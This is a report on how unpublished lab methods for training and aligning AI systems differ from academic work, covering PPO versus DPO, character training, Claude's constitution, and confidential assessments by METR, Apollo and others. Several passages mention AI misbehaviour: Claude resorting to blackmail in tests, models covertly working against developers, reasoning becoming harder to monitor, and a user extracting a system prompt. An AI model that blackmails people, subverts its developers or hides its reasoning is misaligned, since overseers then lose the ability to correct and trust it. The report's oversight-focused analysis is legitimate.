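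Nobody has measured how much research time outsiders lost this way, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose 20 teams of ten people spent half their time for four months on methods they would otherwise have avoided. That comes to 20 × 10 × 0.5 × ⅓, or about 33 person-years. With five such teams, it would be about eight. Both figures are guesses, and they overstate the loss because they count all the work as wasted. Process reward models are still useful for choosing among answers, and Qin and colleagues learned something about training data regardless of what OpenAI had done.

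Withholding the training methods may have hurt users more than researchers. Nathan Lambert reported in Interconnects that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Lambert thought OpenAI's price partly reflected the lack of competitors, though R1 may also have been cheaper to run.

For alignment researchers, the most serious consequence may have been a false sense of security. If process rewards had a negative alignment tax, companies would adopt them for commercial reasons, and the leading models would learn to reason in ways that people had approved. DeepSeek took nearly the opposite view and put few limits on R1-Zero's reasoning because it suspected human reasoning patterns would hold the model back.

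To stop R1 from switching languages, DeepSeek rewarded it for reasoning in a single language and found that this slightly lowered its performance. The company accepted the loss because users preferred the more readable reasoning. A company that cared only about test scores would have had a reason to leave the reward out. Researchers who had relied on the 2023 result would not have expected this conflict between performance and readability.

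### Overestimates of Claude's computing power

Outsiders have also misjudged how much computing power goes into a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude's training had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan said that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability.

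Hidden successes can cause this kind of error. Suppose a lab's unpublished methods let it train a model with a third of the computing power that older methods would need. An outsider who sees only the model's performance, and assumes the lab used the older methods, will estimate three times the computing power the lab actually used. This may not explain every overestimate, because outsiders can also base their estimates on how many chips a company owns and how long it ran them.

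The error makes money and hardware look more important than they are, and methods less important. It is much easier to correct than the misreading of o1, because Anthropic could say that the estimates were too high without revealing the methods that made its training cheaper.

### The reported technique behind Astra

In September 2026, outsiders learned of a possible new training method from the press. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve the performance of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. The technique might also have made the model's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report.

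OpenAI agreed with outsiders that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but said it hadn't intended this. It denied that the model was reasoning in a hidden layer, where nobody could read it, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time.

OpenAI's account from the same week, *Path to Astra*, describes the training too broadly for outsiders to settle the dispute. The company's public summary of training content doesn't help much either, because it covers data and not techniques.

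Researchers who want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning need to know why Astra writes less of it down. If a deliberate technique is responsible, OpenAI could weigh its benefits against the loss of transparency, and other companies could decide whether to avoid it. If the change is an accidental effect of ordinary training, it may appear in other companies' models too.

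## Alignment methods in use and alignment methods in papers

The wrong guesses about o1 concerned a method for making models more capable. Academic research has also differed from company practice in alignment, meaning how developers train a model on people's preferences, give it a character and teach it values. Companies had announced much of this work, so the gaps seem to come more from unpublished training recipes, high costs and academics' choice of subjects than from complete secrecy.

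### Preference tuning with and without a reward model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both start from people's choices between pairs of responses but use those choices differently.

PPO relies on a reward model, which learns from the comparisons by treating the gap between two responses' scores as a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

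Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The main model then writes new responses, and PPO adjusts it in small steps to increase:

score of the response − β × log(π ÷ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the probability the main model gives the response, and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. The second term penalizes drift from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could learn to write strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

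DPO skips the reward model. For any set of scores, it is possible to work out exactly which model would maximise the expression above. Working backwards, any model implies a set of scores, equal to β × log(π ÷ π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting these implied scores into the first formula gives the DPO loss, where *w* is the response that people chose and *l* is the one they rejected:

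loss = −log σ(β × log(π(*w*) ÷ π_ref(*w*)) − β × log(π(*l*) ÷ π_ref(*l*)))

Training lowers this loss. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The developers need only a stored set of comparisons, and the model doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

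In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. They wanted to know whether DPO was really better or whether academics had been using PPO badly.

They first found a weakness in DPO's mathematics. Suppose a model can give only three responses. The reference model gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third, and the only recorded preference is for the first over the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, however the rest is divided. A model that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, though nobody rated the third response. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty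 for giving a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

Real language models rarely give a response zero probability, so this is an extreme case. But in a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23.

The researchers then compared the methods on two sets of conversations and two sets of programming problems. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses between rounds and a reward model or a set of software tests labels them.

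| Test | Measure | Supervised training only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (conversation) | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF (conversation) | Safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS (easiest programming problems) | Solved within five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest (harder programming problems) | Solved by ten programs picked from 1,000 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

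The conversation results come from models with about 7 billion weights and the programming results from models with 34 billion. When GPT-4 judged the HH-RLHF responses, it chose PPO's over DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

Xu and colleagues wrote that PPO beat the other methods in all cases, which slightly overstates their results. Iterative DPO was marginally safer on SafeRLHF, though its responses were much less helpful. DPO's 0.0% on CodeContest looks like the result of a collapsed training run, since the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. That score is weak evidence of what a better-tuned version of DPO could do.

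"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" shows how badly PPO can perform with the wrong settings, which may be its most useful finding for outsiders. On the easiest APPS problems, a basic version of PPO cut the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. A researcher who had tried only that version would have reported in good faith that PPO made the model much worse. Rescaling the training signal to keep it in a steady range brought the share back to 38.1%. Adding much larger batches of examples raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

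None of these improvements was secret. The first two were common in other kinds of reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues credited the third to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, although other researchers had rarely discussed it. OpenAI had also disclosed that it used PPO, so outsiders had neglected a published method.

#### Cost as a rival explanation

Academics may simply have chosen DPO because it is cheaper. PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, which DeepSeek left out when it trained R1. DPO needs only the first two. The large batches that helped PPO most on programming problems raise its computing costs further.

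PPO's advantage over plain supervised training also depended on model size. On the easiest APPS problems, with a model of 7 billion weights, PPO scored 0.6 percentage points lower than supervised training. It scored 2.7 points higher with 13 billion weights and 5.8 points higher with 34 billion. A university group that could afford only the smallest model would have seen no reason to choose PPO over supervised training, but it would still have had a reason to choose PPO over iterative DPO, which scored 8.5 points lower than PPO at that size.

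Companies with far larger budgets later adopted DPO too. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that Meta used it for Llama 3 and Alibaba for Qwen 2, whereas the earlier models in the study relied on PPO. Alibaba added a second stage that resembles iterative DPO, in which a reward model picks the best and worst of the model's new responses. This suggests that DPO's simplicity appeals even to developers who can afford PPO.

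The division between the two camps has since become less clear. Some open developers have combined DPO with reinforcement learning, for example to train Instella-MoE. Outsiders can't easily tell which methods OpenAI and Anthropic now use. Chalkidis found that the companies' reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how they use human preference data, or whether they still use it.

Cost explains the academic preference for DPO better than secrecy does, though the two can reinforce each other. If labs had documented their experience with PPO better, small groups could have avoided the settings that made it fail and would have had less reason to give up on it.

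### Character training

Cost is a weaker explanation for the gap in academic research on character training. This training gives an assistant lasting traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness, that affect how it handles many kinds of conversation. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) calls it a critical part of industry post-training that academics had effectively not studied. The team includes Nathan Lambert, who had tried to work out how OpenAI trained o1, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

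Anthropic described its character training in a June 2024 post. The training used a version of Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and compares responses according to written principles. OpenAI published its Model Spec. But neither company had released a full procedure when Maiya and colleagues published what they describe as the first open version of the method, about 17 months after Anthropic's post.

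Their procedure has three steps:

1. They wrote a short constitution for each character, with about ten statements in the first person. One line for the humorous character reads, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. They gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered a set of prompts in character. The model they wanted to train answered the same prompts without the constitution. They then used DPO to make the in-character answers more likely and the ordinary ones less likely.
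3. They had the newly trained model write about itself, for example as a Wikipedia-style biography, and hold conversations with a copy of itself. This produced 10,000 pieces of self-description and 2,000 conversations, which they used for another round of supervised training.

The last step is meant to teach details of the character that the short constitution leaves out. The team applied the procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 11 characters for each. The characters included sarcastic, poetic and loving assistants, and one that hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

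To see how deep the change went, the researchers told each model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They then used a separate small model, trained to recognise the 11 characters, to check whether the character was still there. Characters created by an instruction at the start of a conversation often disappeared. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The full training procedure gave the best results on average.

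In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a bland assistant's voice, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". The table shows how reliably the classifier recognised the character in the second reply, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

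The training also made different models more alike. The researchers had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving character.

General ability mostly changed little, but the malicious character lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because its training examples included subtly wrong answers. Even the benign characters tested on Qwen lowered its score on a truthfulness test by about seven points.

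Before this work, academics who wanted to change an assistant's character mostly relied on instructions and activation steering, the two approaches that proved less reliable in the comparison. Companies were already using training to make an assistant's character last, but someone who had read only the academic literature could reasonably have concluded that an AI system's character is superficial and that a clever prompt can remove it.

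Academics could have found this out earlier, since the models were small and the procedure combined techniques that anyone could use. A more likely obstacle is that academics who work on post-training are rewarded for higher scores on standard tests, and no standard test of character existed. Maiya and colleagues had to develop their own. The lack of a published recipe probably also discouraged researchers, since they couldn't show that a procedure they invented resembled what the companies did.

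The results show that character training works on small models, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI uses the same method. The researchers used AI models to judge the responses, and they recommend that others repeat the tests with human raters.

### The document behind Claude's values

Outsiders learned about another part of Anthropic's training by accident. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss tried to make the model reveal its system message, the instructions a company places before a conversation. The output included part of a long text called "soul overview", which described the values Claude should have (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). Weiss eventually extracted about 14,000 tokens of it.

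Language models often invent convincing documents, so Weiss generated the passage ten more times. The only difference was one missing parenthesis. In later comments, he added that some sections matched another user's extraction word for word, even though the two had started from different contexts. He couldn't rule out an invention that the model repeated consistently, but thought memorisation was more likely.

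By 2 December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, had confirmed that the text was "based on a real document", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. She said that the company had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning, and planned to release the full version.

Anthropic published the constitution the following month. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported the release for Bloomberg on the afternoon of 21 January 2026, 50 days after Askell's confirmation became public, though some accounts date it to 22 January. The published text has more than 35,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*. It is about two and a half times as long as the extracted version, either because Anthropic added to it or because the extraction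 missed some parts.

#### What the text reveals about training

Anthropic had published an earlier constitution in 2023, which took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Until the extraction, it was the obvious place for an outsider to look for Claude's values. The new document relies more on explanation than on rules, although it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

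The disclosures also show roughly where Anthropic uses the constitution in training. Askell mentioned supervised learning, and Azar reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and rank responses. *Teaching Claude Why* later described part of this process.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the behaviour the company wants from Claude, but it is not a training recipe. Someone who wanted to train another model with it would still have to decide how many examples to create, when to use them, how much weight to give them against other data, and how to turn a ranking into a reward. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, and mentions specialised ones that don't fully fit it.

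This kind of accidental leak tends to reveal the text that a lab used in training but not the procedure that made it effective. A model may memorise a text that it saw many times in training and repeat it to a persistent user, but it has no comparable record of its batch size, its reward function or the experiments that failed.

### What six model families document

Shortly before the leak, Chalkidis, of the University of Copenhagen, had looked for this kind of information in official reports on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. For each model, he asked ten questions about alignment, including who chose the objectives, how the developers resolved conflicts between them, who labelled the data, how much data there was, and how the developers used it in training. He graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete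 account.

Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had high-quality documentation, and in all three cases it covered early models. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 labellers, described how it screened them and shared their instructions. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. For GPT-4, OpenAI said it had collected more comparisons but didn't say how many, and its later reports added almost nothing.

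The other families followed a similar course or had never documented much. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but its documentation for Llama 4 was vague. Google published so little about Gemma that Chalkidis could answer only three of his ten questions with any substance, apart from noting that it had released no data.

Of the six families, only Claude has public preference data. Anthropic released this dataset, HH-RLHF, in 2022 with about 160,000 comparisons, and Xu and colleagues later used it as one of their datasets for comparing PPO with DPO. When a lab releases one dataset and then stops, academics may go on testing new methods on it long after the lab has moved to different data. A method that wins on comparisons from 2022 may not work best on the data labs use now.

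The audit is consistent with the wider fall in transparency scores, but it relies on one researcher's grading of documents. It also covers only six prominent model families and leaves out DeepSeek and OLMo, whose developers publish more than most, so it doesn't describe the whole industry.

### Competition and other explanations

Chalkidis suggests that documentation declined because companies turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and because they replaced much of their human feedback with AI feedback, which left less to report about human labellers. The companies may also have had nothing new to say about alignment. He doesn't rule out secrecy, but he doesn't think it is the main reason.

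The last of these suggestions now looks doubtful for Anthropic. Chalkidis updated his audit on 24 September 2025 and found nothing new about Claude's objectives in the reports on Anthropic's latest models. About two months later, users extracted a long and largely unfamiliar document about Claude's values from Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have adopted the document only after it built the models in the audit, but by November it clearly had something new to describe.

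It is harder to argue that Anthropic kept the text back to protect a commercial lead. The company published it under a licence that lets anyone use it, including rivals, and Askell said a release was already planned. She said this only after the leak, so outsiders can't tell whether the leak hastened publication. Anthropic may also have been more willing to share the text because the training procedure was harder to copy.

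OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's training method, but no comparable statement explains why the full recipes for character training are unpublished. Lack of time, or a belief that few outsiders would care, could explain this as well as competition or safety could.

These cases also don't prove that the labs' methods were better than the published ones. Xu and colleagues tested their own version of PPO, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Nobody outside Anthropic has compared its character training with the open version, or compared a model trained on the new constitution with an otherwise identical model trained on the old one. The labs clearly used methods that academics had neglected or couldn't reproduce, but outsiders can't make the comparisons needed to call those methods hidden successes.

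### Automated researchers that start with the literature

Gaps in the literature may matter more as AI systems take over parts of alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme that begins each project by reading published work.

Four AI agents search the web and write a shared survey of existing methods, with instructions for reproducing each one. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then use the survey to propose their own methods. Each of the five writes a description of its method before seeing any results, trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and receives a score. It can see what the other agents have tried and repeats the process for up to 48 hours.

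The system worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking).

The best automated method also beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the team had collected ideas from experienced researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

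The agents produced 1,601 methods but tended to settle on one approach to each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed a recipe from a 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. They attribute the rarity of reinforcement learning to the agents' limit of one processor and half an hour, which supports the view that cost also steered academics towards DPO.

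The survey may have improved the agents' results. Without internet access, they closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with a survey and 20.7% without one. But the team ran each version only once, and the full system, which had both the survey and internet access, closed only 23.3%. The results vary too much by chance to establish the size of any benefit.

#### What missing methods could do to them

Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when the survey lacks an important method, so the effects described here are inferred. The simplest effect would be that agents start from the second-best approach and spend their time refining it. They tend to settle on whatever dominates the literature, which would make this more likely.

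Published failures could also steer agents away from a good idea. One of the human researchers in the study sensibly avoided preference optimisation because a 2024 paper had found that DPO could backfire, cutting a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. But if a lab had found a way to prevent the problem and kept it private, an agent that read the same paper would make the same choice for a reason that no longer applied.

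AI agents that rely on the same public survey will all miss the methods it leaves out. Suppose five human teams each have an independent 20% chance of hearing about an unpublished method from a former lab employee. The chance that at least one team hears about it is 67%. Agents that have only the survey can't learn about the method this way, no matter how many are run. Agents inside a lab could read its internal records, so automating research might widen the lead that the lab gets from unpublished methods.

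However, agents can run many experiments and change course. On two of the ten problems, they switched from supervised training to preference optimisation when it scored better. In a separate trial, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, and the scores were at least as good as before. Agents could plausibly rediscover a missing method if it works on a small model within half an hour. They would be much less likely to rediscover a method like PPO for programming problems, because its gains there appeared only with larger models and compute-heavy settings.

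One of the team's experiments suggests that some gaps may matter little. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. That attempt used only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

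This is encouraging for anyone who works without a lab's private methods. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with problems that no test covers yet.

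## Confidential assessments and sharing between labs

A lab that won't publish a method can still describe it to a few people who agree to keep it secret. Staff at another lab can use it to make their own models safer, and independent assessors can tell the public whether the lab's safety claims are sound. Labs made more agreements with both groups in 2025 and 2026, but most of these concern risks and failures, not the training methods that prevent them.

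### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading American developers support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, every member firm signed a voluntary agreement to exchange sensitive information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

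- vulnerabilities and flaws, such as jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

All three categories describe what can go wrong. When Anthropic found that Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, it could perhaps have reported this to the other members as a flaw. But it had no particular reason under the agreement to describe the stories and advice conversations that largely fixed the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, which lists updates up to May 2026, has the same three categories.

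Members seem to share somewhat more than this in practice. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported exchanges ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A "safety protocol" could equally be a training method or a rule about who can use a model. The Forum gave no examples and didn't say how much each firm had contributed.

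The agreement is also secret. In an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one participant couldn't find out whether or how the Forum enforces it. They thought the Forum could still become a useful channel for safety research. A lab's lawyers and press officers might let staff share a worrying result with other labs even if they wouldn't let them publish it.

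The Forum has set up legal safeguards meant to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals, so labs have one less excuse for refusing to share a defence privately. But outsiders can't see which labs share what, so they can't judge a lab's motives by what it shares privately.

Researchers at universities, independent groups and companies such as DeepSeek don't take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and to give the wider safety community some tools that are too sensitive to publish. A brief from May also describes voluntary exchanges with governments, in which a developer might tell an agency about early findings from its own tests (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). If these channels grow, more organisations will know about unpublished defences, but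 people who rely on published papers still won't.

### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

Independent assessors, unlike rival labs, usually see confidential information so that they can report something to the public. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes.

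The process had four stages:

1. METR sent the companies a questionnaire. They gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could ask METR to remove a fact or to leave out which company it concerned.
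4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it.

METR considered the last of these terms a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval.

The report opens with a statement from METR that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". This resembles an auditor's opinion, in which someone who has seen a company's accounts vouches for them to people who haven't. METR admitted that judging importance was subjective. It had also agreed to remove some interesting details that supported its main claims, without mentioning each removal.

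The statement is useful for knowing whether the missing facts would change METR's view of the risk, but much less useful for making a model safer. METR could learn of an excellent training method, leave it out at a company's request, and truthfully report that nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

#### The option to leave silently

METR let companies "exit silently" for any reason at any point before they approved the release of their information. It disclosed this rule in a footnote to its summary. In the summary, METR named the four participants but didn't say whether any other company had started and left.

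Such a rule can create its own file-drawer problem. Suppose ten companies begin an assessment and three have serious problems. If two of the three withdraw, the public report covers eight companies, one with a serious problem, and readers will put the rate at 12.5% instead of 30%. If the assessor could reveal that ten companies had started, readers would know that between one and three of the ten had serious problems.

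A company that leaves also avoids the suspicion that silence usually raises. If readers knew it had withdrawn, they would suspect bad news, which would give the company a reason to stay. But if they can't distinguish it from a company that METR never approached, it can leave with little harm to its reputation. The rule creates the kind of doubt that Dye described, in which others can't tell whether someone is withholding bad news or has no news to report.

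The option may still have been worth offering. If METR had refused it, perhaps only five of the ten companies in the example would have joined, all of them confident of a good result. METR would then have reported no serious problems, which is further from the truth than 12.5%. METR was also designing a process with no established template, and it needed the companies' cooperation.

That need affected its other decisions. METR said it kept a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It stood by its conclusions but called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. A reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

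### The questions METR could not ask

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project at METR, described a less visible limit in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). According to Cotra, METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions to support it. Each question had to have an immediately obvious connection to misalignment.

METR could ask about a specific worry, such as whether a company's models were built to reason in "neuralese" (an internal code that people can't read) instead of English. All four companies said theirs were not. But METR couldn't ask open-ended questions such as "describe your training process in detail".

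That question is the most likely to uncover a hidden success, because an assessor can't ask by name about a technique that only the lab has thought of. The same problem affects unknown dangers. Even if a lab honestly answers "no" when asked about neuralese, some other change in training may have made a model's reasoning harder to read.

The companies' answers were also very formal. Cotra's contacts passed them up to their managers, lawyers and communications staff looked at them, and METR received what she called a "Very Official Response". Such a response is less likely than an open conversation with an engineer to mention, for example, that a method worked only after the team changed the examples.

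For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to more of its peers, who raised many new considerations. Cotra would prefer a system in which outside scientists could see all of a company's research from the start, though she accepts that this would be very hard to achieve. Her experience suggests that confidentiality weakens an assessment even before publication, because fewer people can find the mistakes in it.

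### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

METR had much deeper access to a single company for its next major assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

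Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR told readers that they were missing little that mattered to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions it had noted, but in November it told them that they were missing most of the best evidence. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

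Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is close to a rule for withholding whatever would help a rival most. The evidence concerned the pace of research in general, so it doesn't show which alignment methods are withheld. But a company that applied the same rule to an alignment assessment would remove the training details that other developers most wanted to copy.

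The missing evidence matters more because its meaning was unclear. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. More readers would be especially helpful when evidence is this ambiguous, but outsiders could only accept or doubt METR's judgement.

METR had examined Anthropic's redactions before. In October 2025, it reviewed the company's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, and found the redactions in the public version "justified on balance" (METR, 2025). For a review of a similar report the following March, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). Both of those reports were Anthropic's own, whereas in November 2026 Anthropic cut evidence from a report by METR.

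#### A private report that differed from the public one

Another METR review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what a confidential reader can achieve. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report for the review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' claims about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

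In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

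The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was to two, and they couldn't have discovered this from public documents. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, and METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Companies had begun to promise outsiders more access before METR published these reviews. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show such information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and conclusions.

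On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for most of them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect this | Two reports, including questions it couldn't answer |
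| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | One report, about released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These assessments come closer to examining alignment methods than the Frontier Risk Report did. Apollo wants to know whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, and OpenAI has agreed to show it relevant training data and records of "training interventions". If OpenAI has secretly changed its training to fix a problem, Apollo's staff might well find out.

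Outside assessors might not be able to share what they learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they wouldn't if a company had silently withdrawn.

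*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks of access from early December. They can ask for more access during that time, and Transluce will publish what they asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

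Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish any results about such models. This restriction affects the latest work most, because a lab's newest training methods are likely to appear first in models it hasn't released.

OpenAI had set out its general approach in September. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted labs to have time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, and it does little harm if it ends on a known date.

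#### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics quickly argued that OpenAI had promised more. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list.

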